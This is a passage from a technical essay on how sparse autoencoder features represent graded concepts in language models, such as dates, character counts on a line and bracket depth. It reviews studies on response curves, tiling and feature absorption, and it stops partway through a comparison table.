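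However, the meta-SAE explained only 55.47 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest may be specific to individual features, or there may be too few meta-features to capture it. Also, the published examples are names, sports and products, which don't come in degrees.

The quarter circle shows how a decomposition of this kind might help. The direction at 36 degrees is 0.81 times the direction at 0 plus 0.59 times the direction at 90. A second SAE that had those two directions could express all six tiles with them and show that the tiles belong together. But a trained meta-SAE might not learn these two, because it has its own sparsity penalty and, with enough meta-features, could give each tile a separate one.

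### A response curve at one dictionary size

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of indivisible features, and they advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They found no size that was generally best. When they used a single feature to classify texts in eight datasets, dictionary size affected accuracy differently in each dataset.

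For graded behaviour, a response curve from one SAE is hard to interpret on its own because its shape can depend on the dictionary's size. A narrow hump around 20 degrees may mean that the model treats mild weather as a category, or only that the dictionary had enough features to split a continuous temperature representation into narrow ranges. A broad, rising curve may reflect one direction whose strength grows with temperature, or a single feature in a small dictionary that a larger one would split into several.

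The curves are much more informative when the same concept is measured in several dictionaries trained on the same layer. If the model codes the concept by strength, a feature with a similar direction and a similar curve should reappear at each dictionary size. If it codes the concept by position, the curves should narrow as the dictionary grows, and new neighbouring features should respond in the parts of the range that the old feature no longer covers. A feature that splits by combination with other concepts produces a different pattern. If "warm" splits into "warm weather" and "warm food", each new feature may keep the full temperature range but respond in fewer kinds of sentence. The test sentences therefore have to include more than one kind, or the split will look as if the feature has vanished.

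When features are matched across dictionary sizes by decoder direction, a threshold that works for separate concepts can break up a continuous one. On the quarter circle, suppose the small dictionary has only the feature pointing at 90 degrees and the larger one has the six tiles. At a threshold of 0.7, the tiles centred on 54, 72 and 90 degrees match the old feature, since their cosines with it are 0.81 or higher. The tile at 36 has a cosine of 0.59, and those at 18 and 0 are lower still, so all three would be classified as novel. A researcher who kept only the matching tiles would lose the lower part of the scale. It's safer to run the whole range of values through the larger dictionary and collect every feature that responds to any part of it.

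## Measured response curves along dates, days and line position

Two groups of researchers have varied a concept step by step in a large language model and recorded which features respond. Both found that a typical feature responds over a limited stretch of the scale, or repeatedly along it, so reading the concept's value requires several features together. One group worked with years, weekdays and other everyday scales. The other studied how a model tracks the number of characters on a line of text. The second study is especially useful here because the character count drives a graded behaviour.

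### Years and weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, covers the most concepts. The study used layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries. Each concept had a template or a set of texts. The template was "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside" for temperature and "The date is …" for years. The researchers filled in a series of values and recorded the activation vector at the last token. They used 150 sentences for temperature, 99 for age, 199 for years and 420 for combinations of weekday and time of day.

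To see the shape of each concept, they used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They describe temperatures and ages as forming a line, weekdays a circle and years a helix.

They then trained five types of SAE on the same layer: a standard one with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which limits the active features across a batch of tokens, not token by token) and Matryoshka (which trains nested groups of features). The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features, 8 or 16 times the length of the activation vector. All but the standard type, which has no fixed limit, had 64, 128 or 256 active features per token. The main analysis kept only SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance.

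The most convenient result would have been what the study calls capture, in which a small, fixed group of features, no larger than the number of dimensions of the concept, reconstructs every value of the concept. Dimensions here are those of the space the curve occupies. A circle has one degree of freedom, the angle, but it lies in a plane, so it needs two directions. Even perfect capture would therefore assign a single feature only to a concept that lies on a straight line. The alternative is tiling, which ranges from shattering into separate pieces to dilution across many overlapping features.

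The test for capture is a score called restricted R², which measures how well a few features do without the rest of the dictionary:

1. Take the inputs on which the concept varies, and the part of each activation vector that the concept contributes.
2. Choose the feature whose decoder direction explains the most variance in that contribution. Subtract what it explains, choose the next feature, and continue until there are n.
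3. Set all the other features to zero, and decode using the activations that the SAE really produced for the n chosen ones.
4. Compare the result with the true contribution:

R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²

Here m is the true contribution on one input, m̂ is its reconstruction from the n features, and m̄ is the average contribution. If R² is close to 1 when n equals the concept's dimension, the SAE has captured the concept. The third step makes the test strict, because a feature that points in the right direction but stays inactive on half the scale adds nothing to m̂ on that half.

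Bhalla and colleagues developed the score on synthetic data made by mixing 48 known shapes, so they knew every contribution exactly. The score was best at an intermediate level of sparsity and fell when the SAE could use fewer or more features at once. In Llama, the variance explained kept growing as they added features, and levelled off only when the number of features was well above the concept's own dimension. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

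The benchmark is slightly too strict for SAEs. Two features that can't have negative activations can't reconstruct a full circle, and Michaud and colleagues' rings needed about four. So an SAE could miss the target of two for a circle while still representing it with very few features. This doesn't account for the poor results of the SAEs trained on Llama if their groups are often ten times the dimension, as the study's account of dilution suggests. A more serious limitation is that the published curve averages over concepts and types of SAE, so it could hide one concept, perhaps temperature or age, that did much better than the others.

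In the response curves along years, most SAEs had features that respond to the final digit, and so become active once every ten years, as well as features that carry information about the decade. A final-digit feature responds along the entire scale but still fails the coverage requirement. It has the same activation in, say, 1937, 1947 and 1957, so it can't explain any behaviour that changes steadily from one decade to the next. Identifying the year requires combining a digit feature with a decade feature. The activations come from the last token of the sentence, which in this template is the end of the year, so the digit features may partly reflect the token being read. A template that continued past the date would help to separate this effect from a representation of the year.

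For weekdays, they sampled points from the space around the circle and coloured each by the feature most active there. The features were selective for individual days, but the shapes of their regions depended on the type of SAE. The TopK SAE cut the space into angular sectors, while the standard SAE divided it along straight lines. The model's activations were the same in both cases, so at least part of each feature's boundary comes from the dictionary's design.

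Bhalla and colleagues found weak alignment between their SAEs when they matched features by decoder direction, but strong alignment when they compared the activations of whole dictionaries along one concept. The SAEs represented the values in the same order and with similar spacing, but divided them among features differently. A researcher who names a feature after the range it covers may therefore be describing one trained dictionary more than the model.

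The study also tested whether the model uses these curves. Bhalla and colleagues divided each scale into five to ten bins and averaged the activations in each bin to get a centroid. They then took a sentence near the middle of the scale and moved its activation from one centroid to the next in small steps, within the principal components that explain 90 per cent of the variance. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly and in the expected order.

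This is the graded change specified in the fourth requirement, but it comes from moving through a space of several dimensions. The experiment used no SAE features, so its result is a target that a feature-based explanation would have to match. In the experiment on years, the tracked words were the numbers 17 to 21, presumably the first two digits of the answer. The final-digit features are among the most responsive to the year, but they would not help predict that behaviour.

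### From character count to line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of a fixed maximum width. A model that continues such a text has to predict where each line ends, although it receives only tokens and is not told how many characters they contain. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. For their main dataset, the researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

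The running example has a line width of 50 characters. The last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", which doesn't fit, so the model predicts a line break with probability 0.79. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits, and the model writes it. The count is 42 in both versions, so even a feature that tracked the count perfectly could not predict the break by itself. The break also depends on the line width and the length of the next word.

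To track the character count of a line, the model first adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last break. This is done mostly by attention heads, which copy information to each token from the earlier tokens that score highest. Gurnee and colleagues found that each counting head in the first layer attends only to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The head's attention pattern therefore gives a rough token count, which the head converts into characters at an average of about four per token and then adjusts if the tokens are long or short. One head, for example, contributes an estimate of about 40 characters when it no longer attends to the line break. Different heads switch at different points, and the model's estimate comes from the sum of their contributions. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R²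 of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

The researchers looked for features that respond to this count in a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. They averaged each feature's activation at every value of the count and found ten features with smooth curves that varied strongly. Each rises and falls over a limited range, and for most counts, two are active. On the last word of the example, one active feature responds to roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other to roughly 45 to 65. These ranges are approximate, since the true count of 42 lies just outside the second. The ranges widen as the count grows, much as people judge large numbers less precisely than small ones.

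Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six principal components explained 95 per cent of the variance among these averages. In this six-dimensional space, the averages form a long, twisting curve. None of the ten features covers the full range of counts, but a reconstruction from all ten follows the curve closely, with slight kinks where it passes a feature's decoder direction.

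**Line width.** A second set of features, active on the line-break tokens, represents the length of the line that has just ended. These features also tile the range of line lengths. The researchers did not establish how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the maximum width.

The model estimates how many characters remain on a line by comparing the current character count with the line width. An attention head makes this comparison by scoring how well a vector from the current token matches one from an earlier line break. Before the head transforms them, the count and width vectors match best when the count equals the width, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. The head rotates the curve formed by the count vectors so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. It therefore attends strongly to the line break when the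 current line is nearly full.

One such head would not be enough to tell how many characters remain. Its response is hump-shaped, so its output is about the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Two other heads have different offsets, and their outputs vary most where the first one's varies least. The sum of the three outputs distinguishes all the values in the relevant range, and two principal components account for 92 per cent of its variance.

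Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word vary along almost perpendicular directions. The line should break when the next word needs more characters than remain, and the almost perpendicular directions allow a flat boundary to separate these cases from the rest. When Gurnee and colleagues applied such a boundary to real text, it separated positions that needed a line break from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the error comes from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

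A single feature is more prominent at this stage. The most influential feature on the example prompt activates when the next word would overrun the line, raising the probability of a break and lowering that of "aluminum". Although this feature seems the study's best candidate for explaining the behaviour alone, other features suppress the break when the word just fits, and both kinds come in families. A break-predicting feature's activation also depends on the difference between two quantities, so it does not explain the behaviour in terms of the character count.

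### What the interventions changed

Gurnee and colleagues tested the count in two ways. In the first, they removed the leading principal components of the count from one early layer and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. This is good evidence that the model needs these directions to predict line breaks and uses them for little else. But the measure is an average, so it doesn't show whether the removal requirement is met, that is, whether the probability of a break stops rising with the count.

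The second experiment is closer to the requirement of graded change. At the end of the example prompt, they replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count c:

a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

The researchers made this substitution in three adjacent early layers, swept c along the scale, and adjusted the preceding token to match. Altering only the six-dimensional part of the vector changed whether the model broke the line. The same kind of substitution worked on the two-dimensional representation of the characters remaining. The sweep used a single prompt, and in every case the researchers moved the whole group of directions. They did not steer or ablate one of the ten count features to test whether the model then made errors on the part of the line that feature covers.

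A third test used the string "@@", which marks positions in files that record code changes. Some of the counting heads also respond to it. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a break. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the most likely token. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters. Strings that diverted more of the counting heads' attention also tended to change the prediction more. This supports the account of how the heads count, but it is not evidence about individual features.

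### Why one direction would not do

A linear probe trained on the activations after the second layer predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, so the count rises almost linearly along one direction. Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why the model doesn't rely on such a direction, even though a single feature might seem enough to cover the scale.

The first advantage of a curve is resolution. If the model stored the count as the length of a vector along one direction, neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart to distinguish despite noise. With 150 counts, the last vector would have to be far longer than the first, and the model's layers rescale vectors, which would undo much of the difference. A curve in several dimensions can separate the vectors while keeping them all at a similar length.

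The second reason is that the model has to compare the count with the width. Suppose that it stored a count i as iu and a width k as kv, where u and v are fixed directions. An attention head that matches the two would compute a score proportional to

i × k

For a fixed width, this score only grows with the count. It has no peak near the end of the line. Now suppose that counts and widths lie on a circle, at angles ai and ak for some constant a. The head can rotate the counts by a further angle aε, and the score becomes proportional to

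cos(a(i + ε − k))

This is greatest when i = k − ε, which is ε characters before the end of the line. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but the calculation shows what the extra dimensions make possible.

The second argument suggests that, for other concepts too, representing a quantity on a curve is useful when a model must detect that the quantity is close to another. If more of one thing only has to produce more of another, one direction could be enough. Experiments would have to show which concepts fall into each group, but the line-breaking task is an unfavourable case for a single feature.

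### Do the curves depend on the dictionary?

Gurnee and colleagues found very similar response curves, including the gradual widening, in dictionaries of three sizes, whereas the circle experiments by Michaud and colleagues would suggest narrower curves in larger dictionaries. Gurnee and colleagues describe this way of dividing the count as in some sense canonical, and suggest that the start of the line provides a fixed point from which the features develop.

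Some features did split by combining the character count with another concept. Three features covered the same range of counts, roughly 20 to 45 characters. One was active at all line widths, one responded most strongly on wide lines, and one responded most strongly near the end of the line. A researcher who varied only the character count would see the same response curve for all three.

This seems to conflict with the weak agreement between SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues found, but they compared different types of dictionary, while Gurnee and colleagues changed the size of one type. The count also has a natural starting point, which a circle of weekdays lacks. So far, the evidence that the division of a scale can be stable comes only from this count in this model.

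Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. Apart from reconstruction error, the feature activations specify the count completely, and so does a position on the curve. They prefer the curve for explaining the computation, because a single rotation replaces a long list of interactions between features. They call the extra complication of the feature description a "complexity tax". But they found the features first, after making little progress with probes and interventions alone because they were looking for the wrong quantities in the wrong places. Such a curve is also available only for a concept whose values someone can list in advance.

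### The same count in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers can't repeat the analysis on it. T-Tech tried to reproduce the results on open models in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026). This is an informal web report without interventions, so its findings deserve more caution than the original's.

T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted the line breaks correctly. Gemma-2-9B was correct 77.9 per cent of the time and Qwen3-8B 62.5 per cent. Size alone doesn't explain the ability, since the largest GPT-2 model scored only 19.7 per cent and the much smaller Pythia-410M scored 63.8 per cent. T-Tech suspects that differences in the training data are responsible.

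Using public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2, T-Tech ranked features by how much their average activation varied with position. Many of the top features had a hump-shaped response curve. One in Llama peaks at about 62 characters and one in Gemma at about 69. The peaks of the top 20 features in each model are spread over almost the whole line. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often missed their connection with position. Gurnee and colleagues had the same difficulty when they read text that activated their features. Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers could tell them apart only after plotting the curves.

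The report differs from the original on two points. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the count was already easy to read after the second layer, but in the seven open models that T-Tech probed, the best layer was never one of the first two. It was typically the fifth or sixth, and in one model the eighteenth. The curve also seems simpler in the open models. Three principal components explain 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in every model except GPT-2, whereas Gurnee and colleagues needed six to explain 95 per cent.

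A difference in design may account for some of this. T-Tech used a single line width, so the number of characters since the last break and the number remaining always add up to about 150, and any probe or feature that tracks one also tracks the other. The later layers and the smaller number of dimensions might therefore partly reflect the number of characters remaining, which Claude 3.5 Haiku computes after the count and represents in two dimensions. Repeating the analysis with several widths would settle this and show which of the hump-shaped features track the count.

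### Features that rise steadily

Researchers can support an explanation by one feature only if they find features that rise with the concept along its whole range. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, counted such features for the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row of a table, and the size of a number in powers of ten. They used public SAEs with about 16,000 features for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

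For each scale, they ranked features by how much their average activation varied and examined the top 20. They called a feature selective if its peak was more than three times its average, and monotonic if its curve only rose or only fell, allowing for small deviations. The table gives the counts at the layer with the most selective features.

| Scale | Gemma-2-2B: selective | Gemma-2-2B: monotonic | Gemma-2-9B: selective | Gemma-2-9B: monotonic |
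|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth (0–10) | 15 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Indentation (0–5) | 7 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Table row (0–14) | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Size of a number (0–8) | 12 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Some features change in only one direction, but they are a minority on every scale. The table may undercount them, because Bassi and Tomar picked the layer for its selective features. That choice doesn't affect the result for the size of numbers, where they found no monotonic feature at any layer they examined.

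The table probably overstates how many monotonic features cover a whole scale, because a feature can meet the definition while responding to only part of it. A feature that is active only at depth 0 counts as monotonic because its curve never rises. So does one that stays at zero until the deepest brackets. Both would fail the coverage requirement. Detectors for the value 0 were common in this study, and some responded to the start of several kinds of structure, such as a bracket and an indented block.

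The best candidate is a feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B whose activation increases with bracket depth. The average activation vectors for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, so if greater depth makes the vector longer, one feature could represent depth by how strongly it activates. But the vectors may also point the same way because they differ very little. A probe on this model identified the depth of new brackets correctly 54 per cent of the time, well above the 9 per cent expected from guessing but far below its accuracy on the training data. Bassi and Tomar attribute the gap to the probe's reliance on particular bracket characters, and the feature might rely on them too.

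They did not link this feature to the model's output. Their intervention replaced the three leading directions for a scale with those from a token at another value. This made probes much less accurate, but they point out that it is not evidence about the model's own output. So the bracket feature may meet the coverage requirement, but prediction, removal and graded change remain untested. No single feature in these studies meets all four requirements. The explanation of the count in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closest, and it uses ten features or six dimensions.

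Bassi and Tomar's erratic curves for the size of numbers are surprising, because Cacioli found a very regular logarithmic pattern in Llama and Mistral. The models differ, and so does the text. Cacioli put every number into the same few sentences, whereas Bassi and Tomar took numbers from web pages, where a large number may be a price, a population or a year. Features that respond to those contexts would produce erratic curves. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) also suggests that orderly directions are available in controlled material. It reports low-dimensional arrangements in Qwen2.5-1.5B that follow the order of digits, months and size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". The adjectives had the tightest order, and each concept had its own subspace. These too are patterns in the activations, and an SAE need not represent any of them with a single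 feature.

Most scales with published feature curves are positions, such as a year, a row or a place on a line. A fairer test for a single feature would use a concept that varies in strength, such as how positive a review is or how uncertain a claim sounds, because more of the concept could simply mean a longer vector. Bhalla and colleagues found one such concept, uncertainty in scientific writing, while searching for groups of features that are active together. Even for this concept, which ranged from precise measurements to large errors, the search returned a group of features.

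## How absorption leaves gaps in a broad feature's response

A feature's activation may rise along an entire scale on most sentences and still be zero on a few that belong near the top. One cause is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues identified and named in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Their main example is a feature that responds to words beginning with S but not to "short". On that word, a feature for "short" is active instead and adds the "begins with S" direction along with its own. The model still gives the right first letter and the reconstruction is no worse, so a researcher would not notice the gap from the model's output or the SAE's error.

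### Why training favours the gap

Absorption arises when two concepts form a hierarchy, meaning that the child never occurs without the parent. The word "short", for example, always begins with S, but most words that begin with S are not "short". Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with four concepts, each a direction of length 1 at right angles to the others. The parent was present on 25 per cent of inputs and each of the other three on 5 per cent. Each input was the sum of the directions present. The SAE had four features, so it could represent each concept with its own feature.

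When the four concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer concepts a child of the first, so that it still occurred on 5 per cent of inputs but only when the first concept, its parent, was also present. The SAE again learned a feature with the parent's direction, but this feature was now inactive whenever the child was present. The child's feature pointed in a direction that combined parent and child. The features for the two unrelated concepts did not change.

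Absorption lets the SAE reconstruct its inputs equally well with fewer active features. If each feature responded to its own concept, the parent's feature would be active on 25 per cent of inputs and the child's on 5 per cent, an average of 0.30 active features per input. With absorption, the parent's feature is active only on the 20 per cent of inputs that have the parent concept but not the child, so the average is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25.

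Chanin and colleagues also prove that the L1 penalty falls steadily as absorption increases. Let u be the parent's direction, v the child's, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The two features have these encoder vectors and decoder directions:

| | Encoder vector | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's feature | u − δv | u |
| Child's feature | v | v + δu |

On an input with the parent alone, x = u. The parent's feature has an activation of 1, the child's has 0, and the reconstruction is u. On an input with both, x = u + v. The parent's feature now has an activation of 1 − δ and the child's has 1, so the reconstruction is

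(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

This is exact for every value of δ. The activations sum to 1 on the first kind of input and to 2 − δ on the second. With the frequencies of the toy model, the average penalty is

0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × (2 − δ) = 0.30 − 0.05δ

It is lowest at δ = 1, where the parent's feature is silent whenever the child is present.

The proof allows the child's decoder direction to grow longer than 1, which many SAEs prevent. If its length stayed at 1, the child's feature would need an activation of √2 at full absorption, and the average penalty would be about 0.27 instead of 0.25. That is still less than 0.30, and the penalty still falls all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1. The proof compares only dictionaries of this form, so it shows that training can lower the penalty by moving towards absorption, but not that absorption gives the best possible dictionary.

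Removing the L1 penalty doesn't prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 term, on a larger toy model with 12 concepts. The parent concept was present on 40 per cent of inputs, and the child on 60 per cent of those. Absorption appeared just as clearly. An SAE with a limited number of active features can lower its reconstruction error by using the one that absorption frees to represent something else.

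### Partial absorption

One variant of the toy model comes close to a graded concept. Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary around 1 and kept the child's fixed. The table gives the activations they report for four inputs.

| Strength of parent | Child | Parent's feature | Child's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | absent | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | present | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | present | 0.12 | 1.27 |
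| 0.75 | present | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's feature has almost the same activation in the last three rows, so it adds an almost constant amount of the parent's direction, about 0.78. The parent's feature adds the rest, which is 0.12 at a strength of 0.90. At a strength of 0.75, the child's feature already adds slightly too much, and the parent's feature can't subtract the excess because its activation can't be negative.

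The parent's feature in effect has two response curves. At parent strength s, its activation is about s when the child is absent and about ReLU(s − 0.78) when the child is present. Absorption raises the threshold without changing the slope above it. A researcher who pooled both kinds of input would see a wide scatter of activations at the same parent strength.

Partial absorption also appeared in a variant where the hierarchy was imperfect because 5 per cent of the child's occurrences were without the parent. The parent's feature had an activation of 1 when the parent occurred alone and 0.67 when the child occurred with it.

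### The missing word "short"

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues tested a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the activations at the word's token. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80 per cent of the words and tested it on the rest. They then picked the SAE feature whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe's direction. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

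They scored probes and features by F1, which combines precision (the share of a feature's activations that are on words with the right letter) with recall (the share of words with that letter on which the feature is active). No SAE matched the probes. Features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. Low recall is the more serious problem for explaining graded behaviour, because the feature is inactive on some inputs where the concept is present. A researcher who reads only the texts on which a feature is active can judge its precision but won't see these misses.

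The feature they examined most closely, number 6510 in a layer 3 SAE with an L0 of 59, had an F1 of 0.81 for words that begin with S. In a prompt with several such words, it activated on all of them except "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", activated there instead.

Feature 1085 adds about as much of the "begins with S" direction on "short" as feature 6510 adds when it fires, although 1085 looks unrelated to spelling. Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the figure for 6510, but its activation on "short" is about five times as large as 6510's activations. A search for similar decoder directions would probably miss 1085 because it would ignore activation size.

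Two ablations tested whether the model uses this component. Chanin and colleagues set each feature to zero in turn and measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the others. On "short", removing 1085 changed this difference by more than 6, while removing any other feature changed it by well below 0.5. When they took the probe's direction out of 1085's decoder direction and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. This is much stronger evidence than the cosine, because it ties the effect to the small part of 1085 that points towards S and not to whatever else the feature represents about the word.

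They also tried to change the model's answer by setting the old letter's feature to zero and giving the new letter's feature its usual activation. With the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9, the model often switched letters, but its answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain part of this variation, since setting an inactive feature to zero has no effect, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

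### Counting splits and absorptions

A feature can also miss words because of ordinary splitting. One layer 0 SAE has separate features for words that begin with "l" and with "L". Each misses about half the words a researcher might expect a feature for the letter to respond to, but together they cover them all, and the split is easy to see. Chanin and colleagues therefore had to find all the features that share a letter in this way before counting absorption.

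They used k-sparse probes, which are linear probes that use only k features. They first trained a probe on the whole dictionary with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, then trained a new probe on only the k features with the largest weights. If moving from k to k + 1 raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted the added feature as part of a split. For L, the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01. For N, the second feature made little difference, so N had not split.

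Absorption is what this whole set of features still misses. The absorption rate is the result of four steps:

1. Find the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the split features are inactive.
2. Estimate the effect of ablating each active feature on those words.
3. Count an absorption if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.
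4. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

The measure is conservative because it excludes cases where two features share the absorbed direction or the main feature is weakly active. It could therefore count only the last of the four inputs in the partial absorption table. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, and ablating features at the word has little effect.

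Even so, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. They also found absorption in SAEs they trained on the early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The trend with size makes sense because a larger dictionary can hold more features for individual words, each of which can absorb part of a broader feature.

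Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, revised the measure to include partial absorption and absorption by several features at once. The revised version replaces ablation with a comparison of directions. If q is the probe's direction, with length 1, feature i contributes fᵢ(dᵢ·q) to it. Let M be the total contribution of the main features for a letter and A the total from the other features that contribute positively. The absorption score on one word is

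A / (A + M)

The score applies to words that the probe classifies correctly and for which M is less than the total amount of q in the model's activation vector. For all other words, the score is 0. In the partial absorption table, the score is 0.78 when the parent's strength is 1.00 and the child is present, 0.78/0.90 = 0.87 at a strength of 0.90, and 1 at 0.75.

Without the ablation, the measure can be used in every layer, but it no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed direction. The default settings also count all other active features with a positive contribution, however small, so features that overlap with the probe's direction by chance raise the score. Differences between SAEs are therefore more informative than the score of any one SAE.

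Karvonen and colleagues applied the measure to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, absorption worsened in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption decreased when more features were active at once (a higher L0). Accidental overlap can't easily explain this decrease, because more active features should mean more overlap and a higher score. Over the same range of sizes, a language model's descriptions of individual features generally scored better, so the features of a larger dictionary may be easier to label but have more exceptions to their labels. These comparisons come mainly from Gemma-2-2B. The patterns were substantially different in the smaller Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to that model's weaker grasp of spelling and the other tested concepts.

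### A graded concept with a gap at the top

Whether a word begins with S is a yes-or-no property, so applying these results to graded concepts is an inference. But absorption only requires a word or context that never occurs without the broad concept, and graded concepts have many of these. "Scorching" implies heat, and "furious" usually implies anger. Such words often mark the ends of a scale, so absorption may be most common where the behaviour is strongest.

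Suppose a model replies to complaints, and a researcher scores the anger in each complaint and the degree of apology in each reply from 1 to 5. The apology score rises in equal steps with the anger score. An anger feature's activation equals the anger score, except on the half of level 5 complaints that contain the word "furious". That word has its own feature, which absorbs the anger feature completely, so the anger feature's activation on those complaints is 0.

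| Level of anger | Behaviour | Anger feature without "furious" | Anger feature with "furious" | Mean activation | Mean with absorbed part added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | – | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | – | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

The slope of the best-fitting line through the mean activations is

(−2 × 1 − 1 × 2 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 4 + 2 × 2.5) / 10 = 0.5

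Without absorption, the slope would be 1. Only one prompt in ten contains "furious", but absorption on those prompts halves the slope because they are all at the end of the scale, where a point has the most influence on a fitted line. The model represents anger in the same way throughout the scale, and only the SAE's description of it changes. But the researcher might conclude that the feature tracks anger only up to level 4 and that some other mechanism produces the strongest apologies.

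The mean of 2.5 is also misleading, because half the prompts at level 5 have an activation of 5 and the other half have 0. Plotting individual prompts would show this. The zeros also break the coverage requirement, since some furious complaints now have the same activation as a message with no anger in it.

To repair the curve, the researcher can add the part of the "furious" feature that points along the anger feature's direction. If the "furious" feature has an activation of 20 and the two decoder directions, each of length 1, have a cosine of 0.25, it contributes 20 × 0.25 = 5. The corrected activation at level 5 is then 5 on every prompt, and the slope is 1 again. In general, the corrected activation is

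f + g₁(e₁·d) + g₂(e₂·d) + …

where f and d are the activation and direction of the broad feature, and each g and e belong to a feature that absorbs it.

The sum should include only features the researcher has reason to think are absorbing, such as those that pass an ablation test like the one for "short". If it includes every feature in the dictionary, it equals the projection of the whole reconstruction onto d, apart from the decoder's constant. That projection may track anger very well, but it works like a linear probe along d and no longer explains the behaviour in terms of a few features.

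Full absorption is plausible in this example because "furious" occurs only at level 5, so its feature can add the same amount every time. Suppose instead that the word occurs in half the prompts at levels 3, 4 and 5. By analogy with the toy model, its feature might add a fixed 3 units of anger and leave the anger feature to add the rest. On prompts with the word, the anger feature would then have activations of 0, 1 and 2 at those levels. Its mean activations across all five levels would be 1, 2, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, with a fitted slope of 0.55. Fitting prompts with and without the word separately would give a slope of exactly 1 for each group, showing that the feature still responds to anger by degrees in both.

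### Distinguishing absorption from other gaps

An absorption gap depends on what else is in the sentence, while a tiling gap depends on the concept's value, so the simplest test is to change the wording and keep the value the same. If the anger feature is inactive on "furious" but active on "as angry as I have ever been", absorption is a likely explanation, because a tile that covers only levels 1 to 4 would be inactive on both.

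Plotting w·x + b before the cut-off can reveal a high threshold and also helps to identify absorption. In the proof, the parent's encoder vector contains −δv, so the child's presence directly lowers this value. The table compares absorption with tiling and with a high activation threshold, such as the one in a JumpReLU SAE.

| Cause of the gap | Where the feature is inactive | Effect of rewording at the same value | Value before the cut-off |
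|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | Below a certain value | Little change | Rises smoothly through the gap |
| Tiling | Outside one stretch of the scale | Little change | Falls on either side of the peak |
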